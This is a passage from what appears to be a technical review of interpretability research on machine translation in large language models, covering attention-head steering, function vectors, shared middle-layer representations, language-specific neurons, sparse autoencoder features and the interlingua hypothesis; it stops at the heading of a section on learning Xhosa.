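The team also tested whether activating the heads is enough to make a model translate. The prompt contained only a source sentence, labelled as a question, and a space for the answer. For each chosen head h, they took its average output āₕ over clean prompts and multiplied it by the head's output weights Wₕ. This gave a steering vector, which they added to the model's internal state x at that head's layer for every token it generated:

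x ← x + α Wₕāₕ

The constant α controls the steering strength and was normally 1. Values between 0.5 and 3 worked best, and steering fewer heads required higher values.

Steering 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads made Gemma 3 12B translate at least as well as it did with an explicit instruction. An instructed base model's performance is fairly easy to match. The 270-million-parameter Gemma did far better with steering than with an instruction, largely because it could hardly follow the instruction.

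Prompts with five example translations are a better benchmark. For translation out of English, the steered Gemma 12B averaged 34.9 BLEU and a MetricX error of 4.7, compared with 37.5 and 4.1 with five-example prompts. But the five-example scores appear to be averages over all 20 directions, and translation into English usually scores higher, so the real gap is probably smaller.

Steering only one kind of head worked badly on average. Steering only the translation heads often produced a good translation in the wrong language, such as Chinese or Spanish instead of French. Steering only the language heads produced French, but sometimes just the word "Vrai" ("True"). But in three of the five published examples, steering the language heads alone produced a complete French translation. Steering towards French may sometimes be enough, because translating is one of the more natural ways to respond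 in French to an English sentence.

The heads can start the task, but the rest of the model still has to perform it. The steering vectors are the same for every sentence, so they cannot contain the French for "naval blockade" or any other part of a particular translation. *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between identifying a task from the prompt and executing it, and the steering vectors replace the first step. The ablation results are compatible with this, because a model that stops identifying the task partway through a sentence will also translate badly.

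### Combining vectors from different directions

If the translation heads carry a general instruction to preserve meaning, their vectors should work for any pair of languages. Lasnier's team tested this by combining the language vectors from one translation direction with the meaning vectors from another. For example, they could combine language vectors from English–French with meaning vectors from Japanese–English. Gemma 12B translated into the language set by the language vectors, with roughly the same quality whichever direction supplied the meaning vectors. Wolof was the main exception, probably because so little of the model's training data is in Wolof.

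The heads' output vectors show the same pattern. The team compared the output of the top translation head in each translation direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity between directions was mostly 0.7 to 0.9. For the top language head, it was high when two directions had the same target language and near zero otherwise, except for a few pairs such as Portuguese and Spanish.

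Whether the meaning vectors are specific to translation is less clear. As a baseline, the team used the same heads' average output on 1,000 random web texts, which had a similarity of about zero to the meaning vectors. But the translation prompts also shared a question-and-answer format in which the answers consistently matched the questions. A vector meaning "follow the pattern in the examples" could be just as similar across languages. A better baseline would be prompts in the same format for another task, such as giving the opposite of a word.

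The team also decoded the vectors into their top-scoring tokens. In Gemma 3 4B, the top language head gave "French", "Québec" and "France" for French, and "Tanzania" and "Kenya" for Swahili. The translation head gave fragments in many scripts. Lasnier and colleagues interpret this mixture as a sign that the vector is independent of language, but a vector that does not correspond to words could also produce it. In the 12B model, the translation head's top tokens included "Vegetation", "Planting" and "Party". The 12B model's language head broke the earlier pattern for Swahili, giving mainly pieces of Malay or Indonesian, Japanese and Polish.

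### Function vectors and wrong-language errors

This kind of steering builds on *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023), which found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of whatever task a prompt's examples demonstrate. Adding up those heads' outputs gives a function vector, which can make the model perform the task on a new input without examples. The vectors often contained information about the kind of output a task requires, but this information alone was not enough to recreate them. Similarly, language vectors alone do not reliably produce translations.

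Weichuan Wang, Zhaoyi Li and colleagues applied function vectors to whole sentences in *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*. They wanted to fix two common errors in LLaMA-2-7B, writing in the wrong language and repeating the same text until the output limit. To find important heads, they gave the model ten example translations, shuffled the translations so they no longer matched their sources, and restored one head at a time. They scored each head by its effect on the probability of the whole correct translation, so they did not have to choose a token position.

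The team first combined 32 heads into one vector and added it to the model at a single layer. This greatly reduced wrong-language output but made repetition several times more common in most directions, and it cut BLEU for Chinese to English by 37%. The team then kept only the 12 heads that ranked in the top 100 for all four directions they studied and spread the vector across those heads, which worked much better. The table converts their reported percentage changes into scores. "Error-free outputs" gives the unsteered model's BLEU on translations with neither wrong-language output nor repetition.

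| Direction | Wrong language, before → after | BLEU, unsteered | BLEU, steered | BLEU, error-free outputs | BLEU, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 45% → 6% | 12.6 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 25.4 |
| English–Chinese | 33% → 10% | 16.3 | 20.4 | 25.3 | 28.9 |
| Chinese–English | 4.9% → 2.2% | 17.1 | 14.7 | 17.6 | 19.3 |
| German–English | 2.2% → 1.5% | 35.3 | 35.2 | 35.7 | 37.1 |

These vectors improve the quality of translation out of English, although Lasnier and colleagues write that the vectors do not improve quality. Their statement does hold for translation into English, where wrong-language output was already rare. For English to German, steering raised the average score to roughly what the model already achieved when it made neither error, as one would expect if the vectors let the model use an ability it already had. The comparison is only approximate, because the error-free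 outputs may come from easier sentences.

The effect also depended on the prompt's wording. With four alternative prompts for English to Chinese, the vectors cut wrong-language output by 53% to 80%. When the prompt instead asked what the Chinese translation of the sentence was, the model used the wrong language 99% of the time, and the vectors reduced this by only 9%. So it is unclear how well Lasnier's steering would work outside the question-and-answer format the vectors came from.

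To study repetition, Weichuan Wang's team ranked neurons in the MLP layers by how much they contributed to writing a phrase for the second time, and excluded those that also ranked highly when the model wrote it for the first time. Switching off a handful of the remaining neurons reduced repetition by 19% to 39% with almost no change in BLEU. But repetition was already rare. The 39% reduction, for German to English, was a fall from about five outputs to three out of 2,745. In the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, the same method reduced repetition in some translation directions and increased it in others. These results are weak evidence that repetition has a precise location.

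*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors failed to start tasks in Gemma 3 models without examples, even with 48 heads in the 12B model. Lasnier's team succeeded in the same family with fewer heads, possibly because they added each head's vector at its own layer and at every generated token, whereas a standard function vector is the heads' combined output, added only at the last token of the prompt. The method of intervention may therefore matter as much as the choice of heads.

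### Why different methods find different heads

Lasnier and colleagues checked their heads against those from three earlier studies:

| Study | What identifies a head | Match with Lasnier's heads |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Effect when the prompt no longer names the target language | Four of the top five are language heads |
| Weichuan Wang's team | Effect when the examples no longer match their sources | Three of the top five are among the top five translation heads |
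| Liu and colleagues | Attention to the source token that corresponds to the next word | None found |

The first two comparisons used LLaMA-2-7B and translation from English to Chinese. The matches make sense because each study largely found the heads that its corruption was suited to finding. Removing the name of the language exposes heads that carry information about which language to use, and mismatching the examples exposes heads that carry the requirement to preserve meaning. Still, it is encouraging that methods based on single words and whole sentences, with different measures of success, found some of the same heads out of 1,024.

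Head 8 in layer 31, the most important head in Zhang's experiment, had almost no effect in Lasnier's. This might be because Zhang's team measured the change in the right word's raw score, while Lasnier's team measured its log probability. A head in the last layer that raised the scores of many tokens together could have a large effect on the raw score and almost none on the log probability, but nobody has tested whether this head does that.

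More importantly, the 1% of heads that stand out in Lasnier's experiment do not include the token alignment heads. Lasnier's team checked this in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and attributes it to the different aims of the two methods. An alignment head receives the same source sentence in the clean and corrupted prompts, so patching has little to restore. Averaging its output over many sentences also removes most of the information about the particular word it was attending to. Yet disabling alignment heads severely damages translation, so the 1% cannot be all the heads that translation needs. It seems that these heads pass on the request to translate and the alignment heads help carry it out.

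### Self-repair after ablation

Besides backup heads, other parts of a model can compensate for an ablated head, so ablation can understate its importance. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that removing one attention layer caused another to make up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and so might encourage redundancy. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect for individual heads, especially in later layers, in models of various sizes and families. The repair was partial on average, but it varied between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

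Other heads can compensate for a missing head without being spare copies of it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a model after the removal of three heads that copy a person's name into the output. Two later heads, which normally push that name's score down, accounted for 39% of the recovery because they had less of a signal to suppress and so pushed the score down less.

Lasnier and colleagues did not measure self-repair. Self-repair cannot explain the severe failures they found, because it would have made them milder, but it could explain some of the gradual declines. Quality may fall slowly without the translation heads because translation out of English barely needs them, or because other heads take over. Measuring how much each later head contributes to the right token before and after the ablation could distinguish these two explanations.

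Setting a head's output to zero can also exaggerate its importance. Later layers normally receive some output from that head, and its absence may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to translation. Replacing the output with its average would be less disruptive. The comparison with random heads only partly controls for this problem, since the chosen heads may normally produce larger outputs than most.

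### How far the result depends on the corruption

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend trying a range of corrupted prompts because each reveals something different. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that changing the corruption or the measure of success can change which components appear important. Some corruptions may also put a model into an unusual state, which makes the results less reliable.

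Lasnier's team found nearly the same heads using prompts with one or 20 examples as with five. With no examples there was nothing to corrupt, and no head had much effect. The choice of token position made little difference in the model they checked, and the general pattern held across model families. These checks test the details of the method well, but they all use the same two corruptions.

Changing the corruptions would show more precisely what the heads do. The examples in the mixed-language prompt have no consistent target language. If they all translated into Spanish instead, patching would test whether a head carries the specific choice of French or only the fact that the examples agree on a language. The language vectors suggest that it carries the specific choice, since these vectors can select a particular language.

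The evidence for the translation heads is more ambiguous. Unrelated answers remove the need to preserve meaning, but they also remove any consistent relationship between question and answer. A head that helps the model follow examples in general would therefore look like a translation head. This is a realistic possibility because Todd and colleagues used one set of heads to extract vectors for many different tasks, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes a head that both helps with translation and copies repeated sequences of random tokens. One could replace the unrelated French sentences with French replies to the English ones, so that the examples followed a consistent pattern without showing translation. If a head still stood out, there would be much better reason to call it a translation head. Lasnier's team also did not test the models on other tasks with the heads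 switched off, so their experiments do not show whether either set is used only for translation.

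## Probing representations, neurons and features

The heads that Lasnier and colleagues found transmit a request to translate, but other parts of the model do the translation. Researchers have looked for those parts in the vectors that pass between layers, and in the neurons, heads and experts that produce them.

Besides training probes, researchers compare the vectors for two sentences, count how often a neuron fires, or convert a vector from an intermediate layer into words. Like probing, these methods show what information is present but not whether the model uses it. For example, a probe could identify Russian almost perfectly from one vector coordinate that records whether the source text is in Cyrillic script. But if no later layer uses that coordinate, erasing it would not change any translation.

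### English in the middle layers

To choose its next token, a language model multiplies its final vector by a matrix U, which gives every token a score. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the vector hⱼ from an earlier layer j, as though the model had stopped there:

P(next token | layer j) = softmax(U hⱼ)

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) applied the logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into next-token probabilities, to Llama-2 models. The models' training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. A typical prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur". The model correctly answered 花, but the lens showed "flower" in the middle layers.

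In the largest model, which has 80 layers, the lens showed almost nothing but noise for the first 40. From about layer 41 to 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese word, but the Chinese word overtook it in the last ten layers. The two smaller models followed the same sequence.

Wendler and colleagues are cautious about concluding that the model translates French into English and then English into Chinese, because the lens shows only the part of a vector that affects the next token. They estimated the size of that part by measuring how closely each vector aligned with the token vectors, relative to how closely the token vectors aligned with one another. The estimate stayed at around 20% until about layer 70 and then rose to 30%. They suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model was trained on so much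 English.

The English phase also appeared when the model had to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence and, for most languages, when it only had to repeat a word, so it is not specific to translation.

The language that appears in the middle layers depends on the training data. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, found that Chinese appeared in the middle layers of Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, even when the input was English. BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages, showed no dominant language. Yet in both models, as in Llama-2 and Llama-3, an English sentence and its Chinese translation had more similar vectors than unrelated sentences did, especially in the middle layers. A shared representation of meaning therefore does not have to resemble English.

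The shared space extends beyond human languages. The vector for "5+3" resembles the one for "five plus three", and the lens often shows English words when Llama-3 processes code. When Zhaofeng Wu's team intervened in this space using the model's dominant language, the output for other kinds of input changed predictably. The model therefore seems to use the space, and for far more than translation.

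### Separating language from meaning

The best causal evidence for shared meaning comes from Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*. They ran Llama-2-7B on pairs of prompts, such as one asking for the German word for "book" in Italian and a second asking for the French word for "lemon" in Chinese. They copied the vector at the last token of the first prompt into the same place in the second, one layer at a time.

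| Layer patched | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | 柠檬, Chinese for "lemon" |
| 12–16 | "limone", Italian for "lemon" |
| 17–31 | "libro", Italian for "book" |

By layer 12 the copied vector encodes the output language, but it does not encode the word to translate until about five layers later. The model appears to determine the output language before the meaning. Dumas and colleagues cite parallel work on factual recall that found the opposite order, so the order may depend on the task.

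This result fits two explanations. The model might store a concept separately from its language, or it might store "book in German" as a single unit and have a separate route from each language to each other language. To decide between them, the team took the vectors for the same concept from five prompts, each with a different pair of languages, and averaged them. If a vector is the sum of a concept part z_C and a language part z_i, the average over k prompts is

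z_C + (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / k.

Averaging leaves the concept intact but mixes the language-specific parts together. If concept and language were inseparable, the model should not be able to translate the average.

The team inserted the average where the model reads the source word, from a given layer onwards. The model still translated the concept into Chinese, and gave the right word a higher probability than it did with vectors from a single prompt. Averaging over several prompts with the same pair of languages did not improve the probability, so the benefit came from mixing languages and not just from averaging out noise. The result held for models from several families, with up to 70 billion parameters.

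The model could also define a concept from that concept's averaged vector. Vectors from definition prompts worked about as well as vectors from translation prompts, which suggests that the model represents "book" in much the same way for both tasks.

These experiments cover only single words for simple things, while translating a sentence also involves conveying grammar, tone and ambiguity. They also replace the whole vector at one position, so they show how deep in the network the information is, but not how many parameters produced it.

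### Routing across languages

Mixture-of-experts models show a similar pattern in their choice of experts. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, ran four of these models on FLORES sentences in English and 12 other languages. For each sentence, they averaged the router's weights over all the tokens, which gave a distribution q over the experts in each layer. They then compared it with the distribution for the English version:

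Div(language, layer) = average over sentences of D(q_English, q_language)

D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Martin and colleagues used to decide how many experts to keep in each layer. Here it includes a correction because routers concentrate their weight on fewer experts in later layers.

The divergence was high in the first and last layers and low in between. This pattern was clearest in Qwen3-30B-A3B and also clear in gpt-oss-20b. OLMoE, which was trained almost entirely on English, showed it only for languages it could partly handle, such as French and Chinese. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* reports the same pattern for English, Chinese and Arabic.

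Models also scored higher on reading comprehension in languages whose middle-layer routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between divergence from English routing and comprehension ranged from −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE's middle layers, and from −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b's. This alone doesn't show that shared routing helps, since plentiful training data in a language could both raise comprehension and bring routing closer to that of English.

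Bandarkar and colleagues therefore changed the routing. They found experts that ran on a much larger share of tokens in English maths problems than in general text. They then raised those experts' router scores in the middle layers while the model solved problems in other languages.

| Model | Experts promoted | Maths accuracy, ten non-English languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 22 | 76.4% → 78.0% |
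| Phi-3.5-MoE | 12 | 57.5% → 58.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 9 | 68.9% → 71.5% |

On medical questions the gains were 0.7 to 1.0 points. The same intervention made performance worse when it extended even slightly outside the middle layers. The gains are small, and the team adjusted the settings for each model, which may have inflated the gains. Still, the method worked only in the layers where languages share experts, which is reasonable evidence that the sharing matters.

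The team also looked for experts that specialised both in languages other than English and in maths or medicine, and found none in any of the four models. They counted an expert as specialised if the share of tokens it ran on was at least 30 percentage points higher than in general English text. This result fits a separation between language and subject matter, but the threshold is demanding. An expert that runs often on every kind of text can never meet it, even if both tasks depend heavily on that expert. Running the same comparison on translation prompts would be an easy way to look for translation experts.

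### Language-specific neurons

Much of the work on smaller units follows *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the entropy measure that Gurgurov and colleagues later used to choose neurons for training. Tang, Luo and colleagues applied the measure to LLaMA-2 and BLOOM and selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, leaving out those that seldom fire. Most of the selected neurons were in the first and last layers. The term "language-specific" is slightly misleading because a neuron that several languages share can still qualify, as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) points out.

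Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, separated these shared neurons from the rest. For each neuron they calculated

score = H − λ max rₖ,

where H is the same entropy and rₖ is how often the neuron fires in language k. The second term favours neurons that fire often in at least one language. From the lowest-scoring 1%, they called a neuron specific if it fired often in only one of ten languages, and language-related if it fired often in two to nine. General neurons fire often in all ten.

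In a 7-billion-parameter maths model derived from Mistral, Shimao Zhang's team found an average of 613 language-specific and 2,006 language-related neurons for each language other than English. English had only 46 specific and 603 related neurons, probably because other languages also use most of its neurons, so those count as general. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) also found that English had the fewest specific neurons across several models.

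The team then switched off each language's neurons and tested the model on maths problems in that language:

| Language | Accuracy, intact | Change, specific neurons off | Change, specific and related neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76% | 0 points | −1 |
| Spanish | 63% | +1 | −4 |
| German | 61% | −5 | −18 |
| Chinese | 60% | −1 | −38 |
| Russian | 59% | −3 | −42 |
| French | 57% | −6 | −15 |
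| Japanese | 56% | 0 | −53 |
| Thai | 53% | −22 | −52 |
| Swahili | 50% | +1 | −2 |
| Bengali | 44% | −9 | −36 |

Turning off only the language-specific neurons had little effect for most languages. Turning off the related neurons as well left the model hardly able to answer questions in Japanese or Thai. However, an answer counted only if it was in the right language, so the model may sometimes have solved the problem but written the solution in another language.

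When Shimao Zhang's team switched off a model's Bengali neurons, accuracy fell by 40 points in Thai, 36 in Bengali itself and 32 in Japanese. These results contradict the team's claim that switching off one language's neurons has no significant effect on other languages. All three languages use non-Latin scripts, so some of these neurons may respond to a type of script, or to the way the model splits it into tokens. This explanation fits the title of *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026).

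The neurons' positions match the routing results. Specific and related neurons were common in the early and late layers and nearly absent in the middle, where general neurons dominated. General neurons became common again in the last layer, possibly because all languages share one vocabulary there.

### Attention heads that languages share

Attention heads show a similar division. In *Focusing on Language*, Xin Liu and colleagues ranked heads by how much they helped a model predict Wikipedia text in each language. The heads that ranked highly for every language made up about 1% of all heads in Aya-23-8B and 5% in Llama-3.2-3B. Switching them off lowered the average score for summarising news from 78.5 to 66.2 in Aya and from 66.3 to 49.6 in Llama. Switching off random heads changed the score by less than a point.

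The team also selected the top 2% of heads for each language, leaving out the general ones. Switching off the Chinese heads in Aya raised its perplexity on Chinese from 8.7 to 14.1, compared with 8.9 when random heads were switched off. With few exceptions, switching off each set did the most damage to its own language. Some of these heads also influence which language the model writes in. Mistral-7B summarised Vietnamese articles in Vietnamese only 35% of the time, but switching off a small share of heads chosen for their importance to English raised this to 100%. The language heads that Lasnier and colleagues found by patching have a similar effect in translation.

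*Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?* (2026) masked heads one after another and found much the same division, with some heads specific to English, some to Hindi and some to neither.

Retrieval-transition heads sound more like a translation mechanism. In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues hid an English sentence in a long English text and asked about it in another language. They scored each head by how often its attention peaked on the English token that matched the foreign token the model was writing, much as Liu and colleagues scored token alignment heads. Only 3% to 8% of the heads in Qwen2.5-7B scored above 0.1, and the highest-scoring were mostly in the middle layers. These heads differed from ordinary retrieval heads, which copy a fact without changing its language. For English, German and Swahili, the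 top 15 heads of each type had only two in common.

Patel's team then disabled 25 heads of each kind and gave the models tasks in a single language, with nothing to translate. The table shows accuracy on school maths problems for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

| Language | Intact | 25 random heads off | 25 retrieval heads off | 25 retrieval-transition heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 73.2% | 69.2% | 56.0% | 3.6% |
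| Chinese | 62.4% | 55.6% | 42.0% | 5.6% |
| German | 59.2% | 56.0% | 38.8% | 15.2% |
| Swahili | 48.0% | 27.2% | 18.8% | 2.4% |

The heads that Patel's team selected for carrying information from one language to another were also vital for doing maths in English. The team take this as evidence that the model uses these heads to turn internal concepts into words in any language. A less specific explanation is that the heads help keep long text coherent. When the team disabled them in Qwen2.5-7B, the model often produced repetitive or nonsensical text. On either explanation, the heads are not used only for translation.

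These heads probably overlap a good deal with the token alignment heads, yet disabling the alignment heads did little harm on some multiple-choice tests. The damage was much greater on the maths problems, perhaps because they required several steps of written reasoning.

### Features that start a translation

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It expands a model's internal vector h into a much longer list of numbers a, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the vector from that list:

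a = f(Wₑh + bₑ), ĥ = W_d a + b_d

The function f sets small values to zero, and training brings the rebuilt vector ĥ as close as possible to h. Each entry in the vector a is a feature, and its column in W_d is the direction in which that feature pushes the model's vector. A researcher can set one feature to zero, or double it, and see how the output changes.

In *Finding the Translation Switch*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for translation features in Gemma-2-2B-IT. Their autoencoders turned the 2,304 numbers in each vector into 16,384 features. Across all layers, they found 1,004 features that were active in at least 60% of sampled translation prompts at the end of the source text, the name of the target language or the end of the prompt. From these, they kept the 45 that pushed the vector in almost the same direction as the main trend among the candidates in their layer.

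Neither step compared translation with any other task, so a feature that responds to every instruction, or to every mention of a language, could pass both. The second step also can only measure whether different features have similar directions, because each feature in this kind of autoencoder has one fixed direction whatever the text.

The features did have large effects. Setting the most consistent ones in layer 25 to zero, at the very end of the model, raised the share of unfaithful outputs by 48 percentage points and lowered COMET by 8.5. Features that agreed poorly with the others had little effect. Doubling just one feature in layer 12, which the team had found using only English-to-Chinese prompts, helped with all four target languages:

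| Target language | Unfaithful outputs | COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 19.2% → 10.4% | 73.6 → 78.0 |
| Japanese | 30.8% → 17.9% | 44.8 → 47.6 |
| Russian | 29.5% → 16.4% | 54.4 → 55.6 |
| Arabic | 42.5% → 29.5% | 40.5 → 42.0 |

"Unfaithful" here includes text in the wrong language, empty answers and refusals. In the published examples, the model translated the source sentence when the feature was doubled. Without the doubling, it replied to the sentence as if in conversation, elaborated on its topic or continued it.

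The feature seems to trigger translation rather than perform it. Doubling it made the model more likely to open with a label such as "Translation:" (from 46% to 77% for Arabic), and a model that has written such a label is very likely to continue with a translation. For Russian, unfaithful outputs fell by 13 percentage points, but average COMET rose by only 1.2. If the other translations stayed the same, each output that became faithful gained about nine points on average, so there is no sign that the model became better at translating. Scoring only the sentences that it already translated without the doubling would settle whether it did.

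Xinwei Wu's team also used the features to choose training data. They fine-tuned the model on 20,000 good translations that had activated the features least, which cut unfaithful outputs to 0.9%, compared with 2.1% when they chose examples by quality alone. COMET scores were almost identical, at 83.4 and 83.3. This is consistent with the features governing whether the model translates and having little to do with how well. Features from this model also helped to choose data for a larger Gemma model, but not for a Llama model.

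### A compact signal and a large shared middle

The best evidence here for a compact mechanism is that one feature can prevent nearly half of the failures in English-to-Chinese translation. The signal to translate is therefore compact, but many layers may contribute to computing it, since a feature is a direction in a vector space and not a set of parameters.

The evidence favours shared representations of meaning in translation, with language-specific processing in the early and late layers. The averaging experiment is the most convincing evidence because it intervened in the model and its result was the opposite of what the rival explanation predicted. By Bandarkar and colleagues' boundaries, the shared middle takes up more than half the layers in both models, with 28 of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 16 of 24 in gpt-oss-20b. Expert pruning suggests that translation may need only some of the parameters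 in those layers, but the shared representations there also serve other tasks.

The main weakness is that most of the experiments on neurons, heads and experts measured maths, summarising or question answering rather than translation. One could test the layer picture directly on translation by switching off the Japanese neurons in the early and late layers separately. If the picture is right, losing the early ones should mainly harm translation from Japanese, and losing the late ones translation into it.

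## Evidence that translation reuses general language machinery

The middle layers of large language models appear to represent meaning in a form shared across languages, as we would expect if a model translates by reading one language and writing another. Brinton and colleagues developed this idea into the interlingua hypothesis, which makes further predictions. They propose that a model reads the source sentence into features that serve many languages and tasks, then writes the target sentence from those features. The model would not need a separate mechanism for each pair of languages, because it already has the machinery for predicting ordinary text.

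They derive three predictions:

1. How well a model translates from language S into language T should depend on how good it is at S and at T separately.
2. Some components should matter both for translation and for tasks in a single language.
3. For a language that the model knows poorly, training on ordinary text should improve translation nearly as much as training on translated sentence pairs.

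The hypothesis covers only fully trained models, so it leaves open whether a model needs to see translations during pretraining (its initial training on a vast amount of text) to develop the shared features.

### Predicting translation quality from each language separately

To test the first prediction, Brinton's team had Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B translate between 18 languages in every direction. They also measured each model's competence l in each language separately, and fitted two formulas to the BLEU scores. The linear formula is

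BLEU(S→T) = β₀ + β_S l_S + β_T l_T,

and the bilinear formula adds a product term, β_ST (l_S × l_T). They reason that if the models had mechanisms for particular language pairs, the bilinear formula should predict the scores better. The table gives the share of the variance in BLEU that each formula explains.

| Measure of competence | Llama, linear | Llama, bilinear | Aya, linear | Aya, bilinear |
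|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalMMLU (general knowledge) | 73.9% | 74.1% | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| MultiBLiMP (grammar) | 29.4% | 29.4% | 23.5% | 23.6% |
| Perplexity | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The product term adds almost nothing. Perplexity, the measure closest to what a language model learns to do, predicts almost nothing, probably because it is averaged per token and languages differ in how many tokens they need for a word. MultiBLiMP tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical version of it, and models score near the maximum in many languages. The result therefore rests on GlobalMMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU. With 23 languages instead of 18, GlobalMMLU explains 60% of the variance for Llama and 50% for Aya.

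GlobalMMLU scores may mainly reflect how much text in each language a model was trained on, which also predicts how many translations it was trained on. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) examined the training data of PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model. Across 44 languages, the amount of text in a language correlated at 0.94 with the amount containing translations to or from English. A model that learned to translate entirely from translated sentences could therefore show the same pattern.

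The product term is also a weak test for language-pair mechanisms. Suppose a model had a mechanism specific to Spanish and Portuguese that added five BLEU points. The product term could not single out that pair, because it adds the same amount for any two languages with the same competence scores. A large product term would not have refuted the interlingua hypothesis either. If a model captures 80% of a sentence's meaning and can express half of what it captures, the translation conveys 40% of the meaning, which is the product of the two rates.

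A better test ignores the competence measures and gives each language one number as a source and another as a target:

BLEU(S→T) ≈ μ + α_S + β_T

Here μ is the overall average. Across 24 languages, the formula explains 93% of the variance for Llama and 88% for Aya. The remaining 7% and 12% include noise and any differences the formula misses, such as any special Spanish–Portuguese route.

BLEU may account for part of the good fit, because it tends to be lower for target languages with many word forms, whatever the source language. The variance in average scores was 9.3 times as large between target languages as between source languages in Llama, and 3.9 times as large in Aya. Brinton and colleagues suggest that writing is harder for models than reading, but acknowledge that BLEU could be responsible. Standardising the scores within each target language would show how much of the fit depends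 on these differences between target languages.

Even a perfect fit would be evidence only against mechanisms specific to particular language pairs. A model with one translation-only mechanism shared by all language pairs would have scores that follow the same formula.

### Finding heads that carry the source sentence

The second prediction requires identifying components that matter for translation. Brinton's team gave the model two example translations and a sentence to translate, then measured how much reading the right sentence helped it predict the reference translation r:

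M = log p(r | matching source) − log p(r | different source)

This search changes the source sentence but keeps the task the same, so it can find heads that carry the sentence's content. The searches by Zhang's and Lasnier's teams could miss those heads.

Activation patching would require a separate run for each head. With Llama's 1,024 heads, 56 translation directions and 100 examples for each direction, that comes to 5.7 million runs. Attribution patching estimates the effects much more cheaply:

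effect ≈ ∇M · (z_matching − z_different)

The vector z is the head's output at the last token of the prompt, and the gradient ∇M gives the rate at which M changes with each number in z. If M rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in one of those numbers, and that number is two units higher with the matching source, it contributes 1 to the estimate. One backward pass gives the gradients for all the heads, and two forward passes give their outputs. The method assumes M keeps changing at the same rate, which may be wrong for large changes in z.

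To check whether some heads react to any change in the source sentence, the team repeated the measurement with two source sentences unrelated to r. In Llama, the average effect across all heads was 3.0 times as large for real translation as in this control, and 5.2 times as large for the top ten heads. The ratios for Aya were 2.5 and 4.3. The top ten heads were in layers 13 and 14 of Llama and layers 15 to 20 of Aya. They were largely the same for all 56 directions between eight languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Turkish.

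These ratios show that the heads carry content from the source, but not that they do so only for translation. When neither source is related to r, carrying the source's meaning is no help, whatever task the head normally serves. Two other controls used a source in the same language as r, and in one the model only had to copy the sentence. The top Llama head had an effect of 1.08 in translation and 0.14 in copying. But a model can copy a sentence token by token without using its meaning, so paraphrasing or summarising within one language would be a better comparison.

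### What else those heads do

The team then selected the ten heads that most favoured the correct translation into each target language and fixed each head at its average output. BLEU fell for all eight target languages in both models, by roughly twice as much as when they ablated ten random heads from the same layers. This is a stricter control than choosing random heads from anywhere in the model. Ablating the random heads still did about half as much damage, which suggests that many heads in these layers contribute to translation.

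Ablating the same heads also weakened the models' performance on GlobalMMLU, shrinking the gap in log probability between the right answer and a wrong one by more than ablating random heads did. The heads are therefore not exclusive to translation. The team did not report accuracy, so it is unclear how many answers changed.

The effect on grammar was much weaker. The average gap in log probability between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences on MultiBLiMP changed as follows:

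| Heads ablated | Llama (gap when intact: 8.64) | Aya (gap when intact: 7.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten that most favour the correct translation | −0.092 | −0.026 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | −0.069 | −0.045 |
| Ten that most oppose the correct translation | +0.179 | +0.072 |
| Ten random heads from the same layers | −0.006 | −0.024 |

Brinton and colleagues see signs of reuse because ablating the heads that favour correct translations reduced the gap in all eight languages, though they concede that these heads "are not completely task-agnostic". Ablating random heads also reduced the gap in seven of the eight languages in both models, so the consistent direction is weak evidence of reuse.

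The heads that make correct translations less likely are better evidence of overlap. Ablating them strengthened both models' preference for grammatical sentences in every language, while ablating random heads did not. However, ablating a head that generally makes a model less confident would have this kind of effect on almost any task.

The two tests may have given different results because a model can often judge grammar from a few nearby words, but to answer a multiple-choice question or begin a translation, it has to gather information from earlier text at the point where the answer starts. The top translation heads may do this gathering, which is a much narrower function than general language processing.

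### Learning Xhosa without translations

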